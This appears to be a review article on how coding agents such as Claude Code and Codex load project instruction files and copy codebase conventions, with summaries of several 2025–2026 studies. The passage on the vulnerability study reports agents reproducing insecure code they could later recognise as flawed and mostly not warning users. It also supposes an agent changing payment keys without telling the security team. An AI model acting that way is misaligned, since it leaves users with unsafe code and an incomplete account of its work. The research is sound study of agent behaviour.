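# Project instruction files and codebase conventions as guides to what a coding agent's user wants

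## What instruction files and conventions are, and how an agent reads them

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. It works inside a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and input text. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses. People tend to give coding agents short requests that leave a lot unsaid. The agent fills in the rest partly from the existing code and the instruction file in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its recorded history. The instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness gives the agent at the start of work. Some researchers call it a context file or a configuration file.

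Suppose someone working on a to-do application types "add an endpoint that returns a task". An endpoint is an address at which a web service answers requests, so a program that requests task 17 should get task 17 back. Almost everything else is unspecified. The address could be `/tasks/17` or `/task?id=17`. The reply could give the creation date as `created_at` or `createdAt`. If task 17 does not exist, the service could return the error code 404, with or without a message, or an empty result. The agent has to pick a file for the new code, decide whether to write tests and in what style, and word the commit message that records the change in the project's history. It also has to decide whether one user may fetch another user's task, which matters more than how the date field is spelled.

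The direct request is what the user types. Implicit intent is whatever the user wants or the project requires that the direct request leaves out, and the specification gap is the difference between the written instructions and what their author wants. Some implicit intent consists of settled opinions that the user did not bother to type. Other preferences barely form until the user sees, for example, the wrong error message and objects, so no file could have recorded them beforehand.

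Much implicit intent takes the form of conventions. A convention is a regular way of doing something in a codebase, written down or not, where other ways would also work. If all eleven of an application's endpoints answer a missing item with a 404 and a short message, that is a convention. Each endpoint is a precedent, meaning existing code that shows one of the workable choices. If seven endpoints did this and four did something else, the agent would have precedents for both. The rule about other people's tasks is not a convention, because only one answer is acceptable, but the agent may still have to infer it from the same code.

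### The loop inside the harness

Instruction files and existing code reach the model by different routes because of how a harness works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can involve hundreds of these rounds, and the prompt grows with each one until it approaches the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version.

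Existing code enters this loop as the output of tool calls, so the model knows only the parts of the codebase it has opened or searched. If an agent looks at only one neighbouring endpoint before writing its own, that endpoint may not follow the codebase's usual pattern. The main instruction file, by contrast, is in the prompt before the first tool call, so the agent sees it even if it would not have thought to look for it.

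### How an instruction file reaches the model

The format's site, AGENTS.md, describes the files as ordinary Markdown (plain text with light marks for headings and lists) with no required fields. The format grew out of work by OpenAI, Google, Cursor and other makers of coding tools, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now looks after it. The site's sample files list commands for installing and testing, a few style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons, and an instruction to add or update tests "even if nobody asked". That instruction would settle whether to write tests, which the request for an endpoint left open.

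Codex looks for these files once, when it starts. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the following procedure:

1. Codex first checks the user's personal Codex folder for a file that applies to every project. It takes `AGENTS.override.md` if there is one, and otherwise `AGENTS.md`.
2. It then goes to the project root, which by default is the folder that contains `.git`, the version-control data, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains. From there it walks down, folder by folder, to the folder in which the user started it.
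3. In each folder it takes at most one file: `AGENTS.override.md`, failing that `AGENTS.md`, failing that any other filename the user has put in the settings.
4. It joins what it has found from the root down, with blank lines between the files, and stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 words of English. The user can raise the limit.

Codex joins the files from the root down, so the files it leaves out when it reaches the limit are those closest to the code at hand, which are usually the most specific. It also searches no deeper than the folder it starts in. If the to-do application keeps special rules in `services/payments/AGENTS.md` and the user starts Codex at the root, the harness does not load them, and the model will see them only if it opens that file itself.

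Claude Code starts in a similar way. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it first loads an organisation-wide file and the user's personal file, then CLAUDE.md from each folder, from the topmost down to the starting folder. In each of these folders it also loads CLAUDE.local.md, a private file for one developer's notes. But it loads instruction files in subfolders only when the model first reads or edits another file in the same subfolder, so the payments rules would load at about the time the agent started on the payments code.

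Claude Code gives the model the full text of any instruction file it loads at launch, up to 4 MiB, though Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Files that load later have a stricter limit, which is 40,000 characters with the smaller of the two context windows. If a file exceeds that limit, the model gets the beginning and a note to read the rest. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user only typed in the chat may disappear.

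For its first year or so as a common format, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md unless a developer linked it to a CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's changelog records that on 18 September 2026, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. A CLAUDE.local.md in the starting folder or above it also counts as a CLAUDE.md, so a developer who adds one for private notes to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading the team's rules. A setting makes it read both. Anyone who compares how agents behave "with AGENTS.md" therefore needs to know the harness, its version, the folder it started in and which other files were present.

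Makers of these tools often describe one file as overriding another. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and OpenAI uses the word "override" for files deeper in the directory tree. Codex does replace one file with another within a single folder, where it ignores AGENTS.md if AGENTS.override.md exists. But when the files are in different folders, Codex includes both in the prompt, with the more specific one later. Anthropic says more plainly that the files add up, and that the model may pick one instruction arbitrarily when two contradict each other.

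### Text that the model weighs

Codex and Claude Code both give the instruction file the same role as the user's own messages. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles in descending order as system, developer, user and assistant. The maker's own instructions rank high, while the combined user and project instructions go in as a message with the role "user", as does the request that follows. These combined instructions include the contents of AGENTS.md, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. Anthropic specifies that CLAUDE.md also arrives as a user message, after the system prompt. The role therefore doesn't determine whether the file or the request should take priority when they conflict, although AGENTS.md gives priority to the typed request.

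Nothing in the file forces the model to comply. Anthropic calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. Sharma (2026) argues in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that the same is true of instruction files generally, because the model reads the rules alongside the task, the code and the output of its tools, decides how much weight to give each, and no part of the agent checks afterwards whether it followed the rules. For example, one of OpenAI's sample rules forbids changing the keys to a payment service without notifying the security team. In AGENTS.md, that rule is only a request, so an agent with access to the keys and a reason to change them could still do so without notifying the team.

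Preventing that requires an enforced check, a program that detects or blocks a violation whatever the model decides. Examples include tests, permission rules, linters (programs that scan code for breaches of style) and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments). In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) says that confusing instructions with enforced checks is the most common cause of lost control over agents. The handbook classes instructions as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforced. Soldani doesn't measure how common the confusion is, but the distinction holds. It also explains why researchers need to study how often agents obey files such as AGENTS.md, which harnesses don't enforce as they do permission rules.

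### What developers write in the files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of what instruction files contain. The researchers took a dataset of repositories to which coding agents had contributed, dropped those with fewer than five GitHub stars (a rough way to exclude toy projects), and collected the instruction files in the top folder of each. This gave them 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot. The files are fairly short, with a median of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex.

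Two people independently read a random sample of 332 files and marked which of 16 kinds of instruction each file contained. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person helped settle the rest. The table lists nine of the kinds, each with an example paraphrased from the files.

| Kind of instruction | Share of files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | Find page elements by their role, never by CSS selector |
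| Implementation details | 70.8% | Name functions in `snake_case`; no wildcard imports |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Business logic belongs in `src/core` |
| Development process | 65.1% | Begin commit messages with a type, such as `feat:` or `fix:` |
| Build and run | 63.0% | Start the development server with `npm run dev` |
| Maintenance | 44.6% | Keep the names and arguments of public functions stable |
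| Security | 14.8% | Services are reachable only from their own workspace by default |
| Performance | 14.5% | Avoid creating objects inline while rendering |
| User interface | 8.7% | Load data automatically, without a button |

With 332 files, the sampling error is around five percentage points either way, so the order of the top few rows is uncertain, but the drop from the upper rows to security is far too large to be due to chance. A typical file would help with much of the endpoint request by covering how to run the tests, how to spell names, where the code goes, and perhaps how to write the commit message. It would probably not help with who may see whose tasks, because about 85% of the files contain nothing on security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers use the files to make agents functional and provide few guardrails for security or speed. This is plausible,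 but a project may keep its security rules in another document or in automated checks, and a survey of instruction files would miss both.

The files also grow. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of them changed in more than one commit, with changes typically one to three days apart. In a random sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Developers seem to add rules as they need them and seldom remove old ones.

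Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a written rule changes the code. They found two repositories that had added a rule requiring four-space indentation, and counted the lines in agent-written commits that broke it before and after. In the repository that used Claude Code, violations fell from 208 of 342 lines (61%) to 939 of 8,516 (11%), so about one line in nine still broke a very clear rule. In the other, which used Copilot, they fell from 20% to 8%. Subtracting these percentages from 100% gives the compliance rate, which is the share of the cases to which a rule applies in which the agent followed it. These rates are not directly comparable with those from other studies, which count commits, functions or whole tasks instead of lines. The researchers acknowledge that two repositories without a comparison group cannot show that the rule caused the drop. A newer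 model or an automatic formatter introduced around the same time could have had the same effect.

### How many projects use them

The practice was still fairly new at the time of the survey. In August 2025 the AGENTS.md site reported over 20,000 such files on GitHub. On 27 November 2026 Sharma ran the same search, which covers public repositories and excludes copies and archived projects, and found about 1.4 million, some 70 times as many. The number of projects is smaller because large repositories often hold one file for each component. Of the 1.4 million files, 719,000 are at the root of a repository, where there can be only one. By then there were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a CLAUDE.md at the root than had an AGENTS.md there.

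Those totals include many small and personal projects. Among the 100 repositories with the most stars, Sharma found instruction files in 52, up from 47 in September. The Linux kernel was one of the additions. However, at the end of September OpenAI deleted the main AGENTS.md from its own Codex repository, along with the rest of its guidance for agents there. The counts don't show how many of the files are good or how often agents load them.

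### Hidden tests and SWE-bench

To measure whether an instruction file helps, researchers usually score the agent's code with hidden tests. These check how the finished code behaves, and the agent cannot see them while it works, so it cannot tailor its solution to them. The best-known benchmark that uses hidden tests is SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a real bug report or feature request and a copy of the repository from before the project's developers dealt with it. After the agent edits the copy, the benchmark runs the tests that accompanied the developers' own solution. The tests that failed because of the problem must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a later subset of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness.

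Such tests measure whether the code works but miss most of what a convention governs. An agent could put the new endpoint in the wrong file, ignore the project's naming conventions, skip the documentation and still pass every test. Conversely, a hidden test that requests `/tasks/17` will fail a working endpoint at `/task?id=17`, even if nobody told the agent which address to use.

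## Existing code as a guide: the identifier-format experiment

A to-do application could return the identifier of task 17 as a number, `"id": 17`, or as a string, `"id": "17"`. A program that expects one form may fail on the other, so developers usually want all of an application's endpoints to use the same one. Few users who ask for a new endpoint would think to specify which form to use.

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this choice and five similar ones to test what agents follow when more than one implementation would work. The study ran 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. In Stage 1 the agents had no comparable code to copy. In Stage 2 the researchers varied the existing code, and in Stage 3 they gave the agents guidance that contradicted it.

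### How the experiment works

All three stages use the same repository, a small to-do service that the researchers built in Python with Flask, a library for web services. It has six endpoints, each in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. The agent has to add a seventh that returns a single task. Zhu and colleagues call the task files local because they handle the same kind of data as the new endpoint. They call projects a sibling resource, which works much like tasks but which the agent has no reason to change.

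Two of the other choices are about names, such as `project_id` or `projectId`. The third is whether the endpoint returns the task's data directly or inside a wrapper called `data`. The fourth is whether the endpoint builds the 404 response for a missing task itself or raises an error that central code turns into a response. The last is whether the code converts a priority number into a label with a chain of `if` statements or a Python dictionary.

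Ordinary hidden tests might have accepted only one of the two options, so Zhu and colleagues wrote tests that accept either and used separate programs to identify which one the agent chose. They ran every combination of agent, choice and condition 15 times, each on a fresh copy of the repository. Fifteen runs are enough to tell "almost never" from "usually", but not to detect small differences. If an agent chooses an option in none of 15 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 20%.

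### What agents do with nothing to copy

For Stage 1 the researchers deleted all six endpoints and kept the rest of the service. All 360 runs passed the hidden tests. The agents used models from two companies in two different harnesses, yet they made the same choices in 359 of the runs. They returned identifiers as numbers, wrote field names as `project_id`, used `completed` instead of `is_completed`, returned the data without a wrapper, built the 404 response inline and looked up priority labels in a dictionary. The exception was one Sonnet run that did not use the dictionary.

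Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to do the job in Python and Flask. To return a number, the agent writes `task.id`; to return a string, it has to write `str(task.id)`, and the assignment gives no reason to add that conversion. However, the defaults also depend on the repository. The researchers left in place a data model that stores identifiers as integers, so an agent that simply passed on what it found would return a number. In a project that stored identifiers as text, the default could well be different. Stage 1 measures what agents do without example endpoints, not what they prefer in general.

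### Which existing code they copy

Stage 2 restored the six endpoints. When all six used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. In all 60 identifier runs, the agents returned strings, although the same four agents had all returned numbers when there was nothing to copy.

Real codebases are often less consistent than this, so the researchers also mixed the two options. They started with six endpoints that agreed, switched one, two or three of the task files to the other option, and left the project files alone. They then did the reverse. The table shows the number of runs, out of 60 unless marked, in which the new endpoint used the switched option.

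| Choice | Starting option | Switched option | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | 3 project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | number | string | 13 of 59 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Response | no wrapper | `data` wrapper | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Missing task | build 404 response | raise error | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
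| Priority label | `if` chain | dictionary | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All choices | | | 21% | 49% | 96% | 4% |

Adoption rose from 0% with no switched files to 21, 49 and 96% as more task files were switched, and it never fell at any step for any agent on any choice. Results varied widely around these averages, though. When a single file used string identifiers, Sonnet adopted them in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Agents switched to `is_completed` in one of the 120 runs where any task file still used the old name, and in all 60 where none did.

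This matters for teams that are partway through a change, such as a team that has decided to move from numbers to strings and has converted one of its three task files. In the condition that matches this case, agents returned a number in 46 of 59 runs, and each of those runs would give the team one more endpoint to convert. The agents had no way of knowing that the one converted file showed the format the team wanted.

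The 96% and the 4% both show that the agents followed the task files, which they did in 347 of 360 runs in each condition. Three files used each option in both conditions, so counting files across the repository would have produced a tie. Of the 26 runs that didn't follow the task files, 20 used the agents' own Stage 1 default, which suggests that defaults still have some influence when the project files match them. For example, when the task and project files agreed on the `data` wrapper, Sonnet used it in all 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 when only the task files had it.

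Agents ignore the project files even when they have opened them. In all 45 Sonnet runs where some project files used string identifiers, those files appeared in the agent's context, yet Sonnet returned numbers every time. In 22 of these runs, the transcript explicitly discussed the conflicting formats. The experiment cannot show why the task files influence agents more than the project files do. The task files are closer in subject to the new endpoint and are also in a different part of the repository, and Zhu and colleagues did not vary these two factors independently.

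Which files contain an example can also matter more than how many do. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a repository in which two of the three task files used string identifiers, and varied which two. Sol used string identifiers in 0 of 15 runs when they were in the files for creating and updating tasks, 8 of 15 when they were in the create and list files, and 15 of 15 when they were in the update and list files. Sonnet used `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when only the list file used it, and in none when both of the other files did. The researchers detected the effect in three of the four combinations of agent and coding choice they tested, but not for Opus on identifiers.

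The researchers do not explain why the list file has so much influence. One plausible reason is that listing tasks resembles fetching one, which makes the list file a sensible template for an agent to start with. Both endpoints read stored tasks and return them, while the other two also have to process incoming data. The runs with one switched task file always used the list file, so the 21% in the table would probably have been lower if the researchers had switched the file for creating tasks instead.

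### Rules and examples against the code

In Stage 3, the researchers wanted the agents to depart from the existing code. For example, all six endpoints returned identifiers as numbers, but the target was a string. The researchers tested identifiers and the `data` wrapper with two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, and counted a run as a success only if it passed the hidden tests and used the target option.

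The experiment compared four versions of the prompt. The first had no guidance about the format. The second had a written rule, "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", and a second sentence that gave it precedence over the format in the existing endpoints. The third had only a line of example code, `"id": str(task.id)`, and the fourth had both the rule and the example.

| Guidance in the prompt | Sonnet, identifier | GPT-6 Sol, identifier | Sonnet, wrapper | GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | Total |
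|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/60 |
| Written rule | 15/15 | 14/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 59/60 |
| Code example | 0/15 | 15/15 | 8/15 | 15/15 | 38/60 |
| Both | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 60/60 |

All the failures with the code example came from Sonnet. In Stage 2, Sonnet had been the agent most likely to use string identifiers after seeing them in a single file, yet here it never used them, even though the prompt contained the line it needed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example is one more precedent to weigh against those in the repository, while a stated priority settles the conflict.

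That explanation fits Sonnet's results, but the experiment does not isolate it. Unlike the example, the written rule put the requirement into words and gave it priority over existing code. The researchers did not test a rule without the priority sentence, or an example with one. GPT-6 Sol also treated the example alone as an instruction in all 30 of its runs. The results support adding a sentence on priority when a request departs from the existing code, which takes the user almost no effort, but they do not show that words generally work better than examples.

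A separate set of 180 runs tested whether the rule has to be in the prompt. None of the 60 runs without the rule succeeded. All 60 runs with the rule in the task description succeeded, as did all 60 with the same rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. This is unsurprising, since both harnesses give the file and the request the same role. Because every run with the rule succeeded, the test could have missed a difference between the two placements of up to about six percentage points in either direction.

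The rule in these runs was also easy to follow because it was short, specific to the new endpoint and explicit about its priority. Agents follow ordinary project rules less reliably. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports a mean compliance of 59.8%. A rule that can override six consistent files could do so just as easily when the rule is out of date and the code is right.

### The same test in open-source projects

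A six-endpoint service built for an experiment may not represent real software well, so Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in four open-source web services, two in Python, one in Go and one in TypeScript. They rewrote the existing endpoints to use one option or the other, then asked the agent to add a new endpoint without mentioning the choice.

In all 945 runs that the researchers could classify, the agents handled errors the same way as the existing endpoints for the same resource. Those runs were among the 948 that passed the hidden tests, out of 960 in total. Changing only the sibling resource's code made no detectable difference.

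Results for the `data` wrapper were more mixed. When the local endpoints returned data without a wrapper, the new endpoint did too in all 207 successful runs. When they used a wrapper, the new endpoint had one in 148 of 210 runs. GPT-6 Sol used the wrapper in 94 of 105 runs and Sonnet in 54 of 105. Sonnet's results varied widely by repository. It used the wrapper in all 45 runs across two projects, in 9 of 30 in another, and in none of 30 in the Go project, where every local endpoint had one.

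Zhu and colleagues combine the two halves and report that agents followed local code in 355 of 417 runs, or 85%. That figure somewhat overstates the influence of local code, because agents also return data without a wrapper by default. Local code conflicted with that default only in the 210 runs where it used a wrapper, and agents followed the local code in 70% of those.

The written rule worked about as well as it had in the small service. When no local endpoint had a wrapper and there was no guidance, none of 120 runs produced one. With a rule in the instruction file, 117 of 120 runs used the wrapper and passed the tests. The three failures were all Sonnet runs in the same Python project. Two left out the wrapper, and the third used it but failed a functional test.

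### Do agents follow code only when told to?

The Stage 2 prompt asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any specific convention. The agents may therefore have followed the code in 359 of 360 runs because they were obeying the prompt, rather than because they were inclined to copy existing code. The instruction cannot explain why they preferred the conventions in task files to those in project files, since it did not specify which files to follow.

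The open-source runs had no such instruction. The agents' perfect record on error handling suggests that they follow local code anyway, but Sonnet's results on the wrapper suggest that they do so less reliably. The two experiments used different repositories, so comparing them does not show how much difference the instruction made.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, provide a better comparison because they gave agents the same assignments with and without such an instruction. They took 20 known memory-safety flaws from open-source C and C++ projects, removed the code around each flaw, and asked agents to write it again from a short description. For each assignment, they prepared one version of the repository in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safeguard, such as a check that the program does not read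 past the end of a block of memory, and another in which the similar code lacked it. They then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

With no instruction about existing code, all five models in the study wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, which fell from 91% to 42%, is for a model that Zhu and colleagues had also tested. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to "follow the same structure and code style", the drop grew to between 39 and 55 points, but most of the effect was present without that instruction. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 20 assignments, but the direction was the same for every model.

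An agent may receive instructions about conventions even when the prompt contains none, because the harness adds its own text. The prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the instruction to "follow existing patterns, helpers, naming, formatting, and localization". *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) records that a section on following conventions disappeared from Claude Code's prompt in September 2025. But according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the new prompt for models such as Opus 5 includes an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code".

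None of these pages covers the exact models that Zhu and colleagues used, so it is unclear what instructions the harness contained. Sun and colleagues tested Opus 5 in Claude Code, probably with the new instruction in place. It is therefore hard to say how much of the tendency to copy comes from the models' training and how much from the harness. The distinction matters little in practice to someone who uses Claude Code or Codex unmodified.

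### Constraint or accident

Existing code shows what a developer chose but rarely why. Suppose every endpoint in a service returns identifiers as strings. The reason may be that the identifiers are very large. JavaScript programs lose precision in whole numbers above about nine quadrillion, so services with such identifiers often send them as text, and a new endpoint that returned numbers would introduce a bug. Or the first developer may have copied the format from a tutorial and later developers copied it from the existing endpoints, which would produce the same code.

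Zhu and colleagues chose the identifier formats in their service for no particular reason, and the agents still followed them. This is often sensible, because consistency has value even when the original choice was arbitrary. But it means that following precedent is weak evidence that an agent understands what the project needs. The study also had no users whose wishes the researchers could compare with the result, so although it shows what agents follow, it doesn't show how often a user would have been pleased with the choice.

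The experiments by Sun and colleagues show the harm this can do when the precedent is a mistake. In separate follow-up conversations, the researchers asked three of the agents whose new code contained the flaw whether the code had any bugs and why they had written it that way. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, and in 76.5% they explained that they had followed similar code elsewhere, which had the same weakness. An agent's account of its own reasons is not always accurate, but here it agrees with the experiment, whose two versions differed only in the similar code. So in many of these cases the agent could recognise the flaw but did not apply that knowledge while copying the pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the problem in its closing message in 11.8% of the flawed cases, Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

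Warning agents to be careful with existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, only narrowed the gap between the two versions of the repository, to between 11 and 32 points. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents built complete web services next to other, unrelated ones. Compared with an instruction to follow the neighbouring services' style, the warning about existing code reduced the harm from insecure neighbours but also the benefit from secure ones. The agents seemed to rely less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good precedents from bad. The same could happen in the to-do application. If the existing endpoints don't check whether the user is allowed to see a task, an agent asked to add a new endpoint may well leave the check out too.

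A few examples of a pattern in the code aren't enough to establish what the pattern requires. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that tries to work this out before an agent starts work. In one example from Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, several filters (small functions that transform data) return a special "undefined" value when the input is empty. RepoNorm first proposed that every filter that reduces a list to a single value should do this. It then looked for counterexamples and found that, on empty input, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. The revised rule covers only filters that pick one item from a list, such as `first` and `max`.

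RepoNorm doesn't count agreement between the filters `min` and `max` as two independent examples, because they share the same underlying code. When the current code doesn't settle a question, RepoNorm can search the project's Git history for relevant changes. Even with these checks, it labels the Jinja rule "observed" and reserves "required" for rules that the project's documents or settings impose. An agent that reads two or three nearby files and copies what they have in common does none of this checking.

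Agents can also miss a precedent that does matter, even when the reason is written next to it. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, repairs certain irregular characters before encoding text, and a comment in the code explains why. In one test, He and colleagues asked an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash to add a way of encoding text in overlapping chunks. The agent kept the repair in the existing function, as the assignment required, but left it out of the new one. Its code still passed all 18 functional checks. This is a single case with a different model, but it is a reminder that the near-perfect copying in the identifier experiment involved patterns that are easy to see and reproduce.

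### Clean and messy code

Existing code gives an agent patterns to copy, and it can also be easy or hard to work with. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested how much this difference affects an agent's work. They made six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same way, but one had far fewer violations of the rules in SonarQube, a program that scans code for poor structure and style. Agents created three of the pairs by degrading a clean repository and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

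Sonnet scored almost the same on the hidden tests whether the code was clean or messy, averaging 91.3% in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones. But it did less work in the cleaner code. It read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work), produced 8.5% fewer, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

These averages cover very different assignments. Excluding the six controls, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 of the remaining 27 assignments and more in 11, with differences ranging from 47% fewer to 44% more. The saving was greatest when the work spanned several modules. In one project, the cleanup had replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that called well-named helpers. The agent could search for the exact place to edit, and it used 35% fewer input tokens.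 In another project, the cleanup had added helpers around an unchanged core, and the agent used 8% more.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and wrote the assignments themselves. They did not scan the agents' code, so the study does not show whether agents write messier code in messy repositories, as the results on precedent suggest they would.

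*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), an observational study, also links better code quality to lower token use. Agents reviewed and corrected 465 sets of changes that other agents had proposed to open-source projects. Each additional point on CodeHealth, a ten-point measure of code quality from CodeScene, where Borg works, was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for file size. They interpret this to mean that agents use more tokens to review unhealthy code largely because it tends to be in bigger files, so there is more to read.

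## Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

An instruction file can tell an agent which command runs the tests and which folder holds the payment code, so the agent doesn't have to guess and should make fewer mistakes. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. The files made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed, and they raised the cost of the work by over 20% on average.

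### The CTXBENCH tasks

SWE-bench tasks come without instruction files from the projects' own developers, so Gloaguen and colleagues built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had committed such a file. Its 138 tasks come from pull requests (sets of proposed changes) that the developers had already accepted. A later experiment on the wording of rules also drew on these tasks.

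For each pull request, a language model judged whether tests could check the change, worked out how to install the project, and wrote a task description and a set of hidden tests. Bug descriptions had to include how to reproduce the bug and what should happen instead. Feature descriptions also had to specify inputs, outputs, side effects and error handling, including the exact text of any message shown to users. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' version, without depending on incidental choices such as function names.

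The researchers then read all 138 tasks and loosened the tests in 25 of them. For example, one test in opshin, a compiler, had checked that a command failed with a particular error message, and the edited test checked only that the command failed.

Each agent attempted the tasks with no instruction file, with a file written by a language model, and with the developers' own file. The researchers mostly generated the model-written files using each agent's underlying model and the prompt its harness provides for writing them. The developers' files tended to be shorter, and an AI-text detector rated them as much less likely to come from a model. The agents also attempted SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with no file and with a model-written one.

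### Success and cost

The table shows the share of CTXBENCH tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

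The average success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with no file, and about 2 points lower with model-written files. On SWE-bench Lite, it was 0.5 points lower with model-written files. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.4-point gain amounts to 13 more successes in 552 attempts, 11 of them from Qwen Code. Each agent's figures have a standard error of about four points, so it is hard to tell whether the files helped Qwen3 and hurt Sonnet or the differences were due to chance.

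The difference between the two kinds of file was significant. Gloaguen and colleagues put the advantage of the developers' files at 7%, which is larger than a gain of 2.4 and a loss of 2 would suggest because it is a relative figure. The success rates were 62.0% and 57.8%, so the first is 4.2 points, or about 7%, higher than the second. This is a reason to write the file by hand if a project is going to have one, but it doesn't show that a handwritten file is better than none.

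The evidence on cost is firmer. Both kinds of file significantly increased the agents' steps and costs on each benchmark where the researchers tested them. An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that developers' files raised costs by no more than 19% for any agent, so the model-written files probably raised them more.

That version called the benchmark AGENTbench and described the results more negatively. InfoQ (2026) quoted its conclusion that the files have "only a marginal effect on agent behavior" and are probably worth having only when written by people. One developer replied that the study actually supported using good AGENTS.md files. The revised version is closer to that view. It recommends the files for specifying unusual coding practices, and advises anyone who hopes they will improve performance to test that first.

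*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a result like this can arise because the average effect is small, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, or because the experiment is too imprecise to find the effect. Gloaguen and colleagues found no repository in which the files made a significant difference, but with 138 tasks spread over 12 repositories, they could have detected only a very large effect. Their tasks are also heavily weighted towards Python, whose tools the models already know well, so a file might help more in a language that models have seen less of.

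### What the agents did with the files

The files changed the agents' tool calls considerably, even though they had little effect on success rates. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program that installs Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Some of this gap may arise because projects that mention `uv` are also set up for it, which an agent could notice without the file. But adding a file to the same tasks also increased the use of such tools, so the file itself had an effect. The February conclusion about "agent behavior" was therefore too strong.

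With an instruction file present, the agents ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files. The GPT models also reasoned longer. On the tasks with developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens and GPT-5.1 mini used 2% more. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra instructions made the work harder.

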